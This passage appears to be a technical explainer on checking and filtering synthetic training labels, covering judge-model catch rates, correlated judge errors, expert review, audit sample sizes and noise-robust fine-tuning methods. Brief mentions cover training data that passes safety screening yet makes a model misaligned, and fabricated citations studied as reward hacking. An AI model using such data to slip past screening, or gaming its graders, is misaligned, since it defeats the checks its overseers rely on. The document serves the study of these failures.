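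A wrong label can also pass the check if the source passage omits an exception or comes from an old edition, and rereading the passage more carefully won't reveal the error. A team can apply the same procedure to a better text, for example by comparing labels from a consultant's page with the current clauses, including their exceptions and definitions. This tests whether the labels are accurate as well as whether the text supports them.

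### How many errors a judge model leaves

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 100 are wrong. A judge model rejects 80% of the wrong pairs and 10% of the right ones. This removes 80 wrong pairs and 90 right ones, leaving 830 pairs, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%.

Now suppose the judge shares many of the generator's misreadings and catches only half of the wrong pairs. Then 50 wrong pairs remain among 860, or 5.8%. In general, if a share $w$ of the pairs is wrong, and the judge catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $f$ of the right ones, the error rate after filtering is

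$$\frac{w(1-c)}{w(1-c) + (1-w)(1-f)}.$$

Studies often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but a judge can score well on this measure and still catch few errors. The first judge above gives the right verdict on 890 of the 1,000 pairs, while a judge that approved everything would be right on 900 and catch no errors.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the judge agreed with a human on 96% of 50 citations, which was enough to pass a test specified in advance. According to the paper, this result could not distinguish the judge from one that calls every citation real. The judge caught 78% of 73 citations that the human had identified as fabricated.

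Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a much larger gap. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, with one sentence in each pair labelled grammatical. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence labelled grammatical. Tang and Qu compared the judgments of three models and of individual people with the majority judgment of the remaining people.

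| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Doubtful labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Models choosing between the sentences | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| Majority of the three models | 95% | 11% |
| Models rating each sentence separately | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than a single person did, mainly because they rarely disputed a label. When they rated the sentences separately, they caught more doubtful labels but also raised more false alarms. There were only nineteen doubtful labels, and results on grammar may not carry over to building regulations. In a larger French dataset, the models that chose between sentences came closer to matching a single person, catching 38–46% of the doubtful labels while the person caught 50%.

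Tang and Qu's main model filter also tended to remove good examples that other models get wrong. They tested ten other language models on pairs whose labels most people supported, and these models scored about 19 percentage points lower on the pairs the filter had flagged than on the ones it had accepted. A judge without the current standard could likewise reject a correct training label of 20 ppm because most models have learned 50 ppm.

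### Judge models in specialist fields

In medicine, LLM judges' agreement with experts varies by task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information from records. For diagnosis and safety, scores were 0.47 to 0.71, but physicians' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.57 to 0.73. Some apparent errors by judges are therefore disagreements among experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges are unreliable at finding false statements in clinical summaries and sometimes reward fluent writing despite factual errors.

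Judges can also be too strict. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), an electrocardiography expert rechecked a small sample of a judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed the answers marked correct, but found that three answers marked wrong were right and another was partly right.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence for judge models. Five experts relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing their verdicts. On all three kinds of decision, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using judges for those tasks, but the other studies show that good agreement does not guarantee that a judge catches rare errors.

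A team can measure its judge's catch rate by planting errors. It could take 100 expert-confirmed labels and introduce into each an error the pipeline might make, such as restoring an old limit or dropping an exception. If the judge catches 80, the catch rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%. It may be lower for the generator's real errors, because the judge may misread the same things the generator did.

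Judges can also fail at screening for harmful content, which is a different task from checking labels for accuracy. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### When judges share mistakes

Teams often ask several models to vote, expecting one to catch what another misses. This works poorly if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem on pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. They express it as the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as the actual group:

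$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if the correlation is 1, because they then always make their errors together.

The main group of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91–93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

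Choosing models from different companies therefore did not solve the problem. Mixing leading models with small ones did reduce the overlap. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. However, the weaker judges also added more errors, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

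Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. The study could not determine the cause. Shared training data, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters could all have contributed.

Kim and colleagues tested a model as a judge by using its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A judge that grades labels from memory will similarly reject correct labels from a more accurate generator. Giving the judge the relevant clauses makes it rely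 less on memory, though it can still misread them.

### Review by experts

Experts can notice errors that checking against a single passage would miss, such as a missing exception or a rule that no longer applies. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two architects and a fire engineer reviewed questions and answers that GPT-5 had drafted about Hong Kong's fire-safety code, partly from excerpts of the code. Two experts reviewed each item and could correct the question, the answer and the references. The team kept an item only if both considered it valid, leaving 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

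Requiring two approvals makes errors less likely to go unnoticed. If each expert misses 20% of the wrong answers and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. The real figure is probably higher, since an answer that misleads one expert may well mislead another. Only one of the three reviewers was a fire engineer, so at least one architect reviewed every engineering question.

Discarding every disputed item may also remove the cases where users most need help, such as whether a seasonal workshop counts as a workshop. A team could set these items aside for discussion instead. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many drafts they discarded, so their result can't be compared with the German legal reviewers' rejection rate of 55%.

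Even when experts agree on a reference answer, graders may disagree on how to score other answers to the same question. When professionals later scored five models' answers to the 100 open questions, the team excluded 32 questions because the scores differed too much, although all 32 had passed the two-expert review.

Reviewing every label is often too expensive, so many teams review a sample. *EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,229 engineering questions about drawings, diagrams and photographs of equipment. Seven reviewers with matching engineering backgrounds checked 500 questions they had not written.

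| Check | Passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the question and answer | 493 of 500 | 97.1–99.3% |
| The image matches the question | 489 of 500 | 96.1–98.8% |
| The reference answer is correct | 490 of 500 | 96.4–98.9% |
| The question is clear and answerable | 481 of 500 | 94.1–97.6% |
| All applicable checks | 474 of 500 | 92.5–96.4% |

Of the 500 questions, 26 failed at least one check. Reporting only the share of correct answers would have hidden the unclear questions. The team corrected all the faults it found in the sample. If the sample was typical, about 5% of the other 2,729 questions, or roughly 140, also had a fault, although a separate review of the hardest type of question will have caught some of these.

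Even experts need guidance when checking labels. The scientists who overlooked made-up citation details in answers about their own papers found many more when they had a list of errors to look for. For the solvent standard, such a list could include the edition, exceptions, averaging periods and the difference between "shall" and "should".

### Choosing how many labels to review

The sample size depends on what the team wants to learn. To estimate an error rate of about $p$ with a margin of $m$ either way, at 95% confidence, a random sample needs approximately

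$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

labels. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this comes to 456. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to about 1,825. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it, so a team with 20,000 labels needs almost the same sample as one with 200,000.

A sample of labels with no errors can still come from a dataset that has some. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ random labels are all right is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A team therefore needs to check about 300 random labels and find no errors to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see.

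Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 20,000 labels are about spray booths, and 20 of those 200 give a limit that is far too high. A random sample of 500 labels has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 20. The team would have to review about 2,800 randomly chosen labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewing all 200 labels about spray booths would take much less work and would cover all 20 errors.

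Zhang and colleagues combined both approaches, auditing all 240 questions that asked whether a design change would solve a problem without causing another, in addition to the sample of 500. For a standard, the obvious candidates for such an audit are exceptions, table values, recently changed clauses, and any answer that could injure someone if wrong. Labels on which two judge models disagree are also worth reviewing, but they can't replace these groups, because judges often make the same mistake.

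A team must not simply pool a targeted review with a random one. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in the 200 spray-booth labels and 6 in a random sample of 300 of the others. Pooling gives 26 errors in 500 labels, or 5.2%. But labels about spray booths make up only 1% of the dataset, so the estimated overall error rate is

$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 2\% = 2.08\%.$$

The separate rates for the two groups are more useful than the overall rate, which would look reassuring even though one in ten spray-booth labels is dangerous.

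### Finding errors from a model's predictions

When a team can't review every label, it can use a model's predictions to find labels that may be wrong. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced an influential method for data with a fixed set of classes. The team trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

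The method then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ for examples with that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. Suppose the threshold for "not a workshop" is 0.7. If a room is labelled "workshop" but the classifier gives "not a workshop" a probability of 0.8, the method counts the label as a likely error. Using a separate threshold for each class helps because a classifier may be more confident about some classes than others. The number of likely errors for each pair of classes gives an estimate of which labels people or models tend to confuse.

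*Confident Learning* found many label problems in well-known datasets, including ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and a set of Amazon reviews. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the label errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised.

Systematic errors are a more basic problem. If a generator has labelled every seasonal workshop "not a workshop", the classifier will learn to predict the same wrong label with confidence. The method also needs a fixed set of classes, but domain answers are usually free text.

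Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, designed a method that can also handle written answers. It has four steps:

1. The base model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. A checker compares both answers with the label. If they are consistent, the label counts as clean.
3. For each remaining question, the model sees a few similar questions with clean labels and answers again. A reviewer combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one into a new label.
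4. The method keeps the half of the new labels about which the model was most confident, and trains on these and the clean ones.

The team added wrong labels to the training data for five tests and fine-tuned three small models on that data. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. "Self-selection" means the model chose which of the existing labels to train on.

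| Test and share of wrong labels | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-selection | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 30% | 65.3% | 59.5% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| MMLU, 70% | 65.3% | 37.3% | 44.0% | 67.6% |
| PubMedQA, 30% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| PubMedQA, 70% | 72.0% | 32.8% | 22.6% | 75.0% |

RobustFT did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but only two to four points better than the untuned model. Its results also barely changed when the share of wrong labels rose from 30% to 70%. This suggests that the useful information came more from the model's existing knowledge than from the labels. Without the checker, accuracy on MMLU fell back to about the untuned level. Self-selection was often no better than training on everything.

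RobustFT relies on the base model's existing knowledge, so like Recall Rewrite, it partly measures how familiar a label is instead of how accurate it is. This is a serious weakness when rules are new. If the base model has learned the old solvent limit of 50 ppm, both of its answers will probably be 50 ppm, and RobustFT might replace a correct label of 20 ppm with 50 ppm.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

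Other methods leave the labels unchanged and reduce the influence of those that are probably wrong. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use the identity of the annotator who wrote each label. Their method learns a reliability score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 for each annotator $i$ while it trains the model. It treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

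$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

If $\beta_i$ is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If it is 0, the label has no influence on the model, because the method attributes it entirely to guessing. In between, the usual push toward the label shrinks by the factor

$$r = \frac{\beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

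Suppose there are four options and the model gives the label a probability of 0.02. The factor is 0.42 for an annotator with a score of 0.9 and about 0.02 for one with a score of 0.2, whose label therefore has almost no effect. This lets the method learn from surprising labels by reliable annotators while ignoring those from unreliable ones.

In one test, the labels came from crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. Their agreement with the correct labels ranged from 9% to 100%. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The team had kept only the most and least reliable workers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical group. With trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

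The method also worked poorly when there were only two options, because a random guess is then right half the time. In a simulated two-option test, an annotator who was right 90% of the time scored just 0.28. The method does not yet work for free-text answers, and the largest model in the experiments had 780 million parameters.

The main obstacle to using REALM on synthetic data is that one generator often writes every label, so REALM has only one annotator to score and cannot separate good labels from bad. A team that has recorded the source of each label could treat each website as an annotator, but the experiments did not test this. Websites that copy the same outdated limit might also appear reliable because they agree with one another.

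*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) adjusts the training loss for different kinds of label error. The paper studies models trained on labels from larger language models to find the names of people, places, chemicals and other things in text. These labels may miss a name, mark an ordinary word as a name, or give a name the wrong type.

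During training, the method finds words where the small model's prediction differs from the label. It uses the model's confidence to sort these labels into probably correct and probably wrong, and leaves the probably wrong ones out of the loss. Separate versions target missing names and wrongly marked ones, because the model's confidence follows different patterns in the two cases.

Choosing the best version for each dataset raised the average F1 score by 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Targeting every kind of error at once often made results worse. On a dataset of diseases and chemicals, targeting only missing names raised the score from 69.6 to 70.7, while using one threshold for all disagreements lowered it to 64.4, apparently because this also removed many correct labels.

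These gains are small compared with the roughly 9 to 17 points gained in the same study by training on correct labels instead of model-written ones. The best version usually targeted the most common kind of error, which a team can only identify by checking some labels by hand. The team would also need a hand-checked sample to measure what share of errors a judge catches, so a few hundred carefully reviewed labels can serve both purposes.
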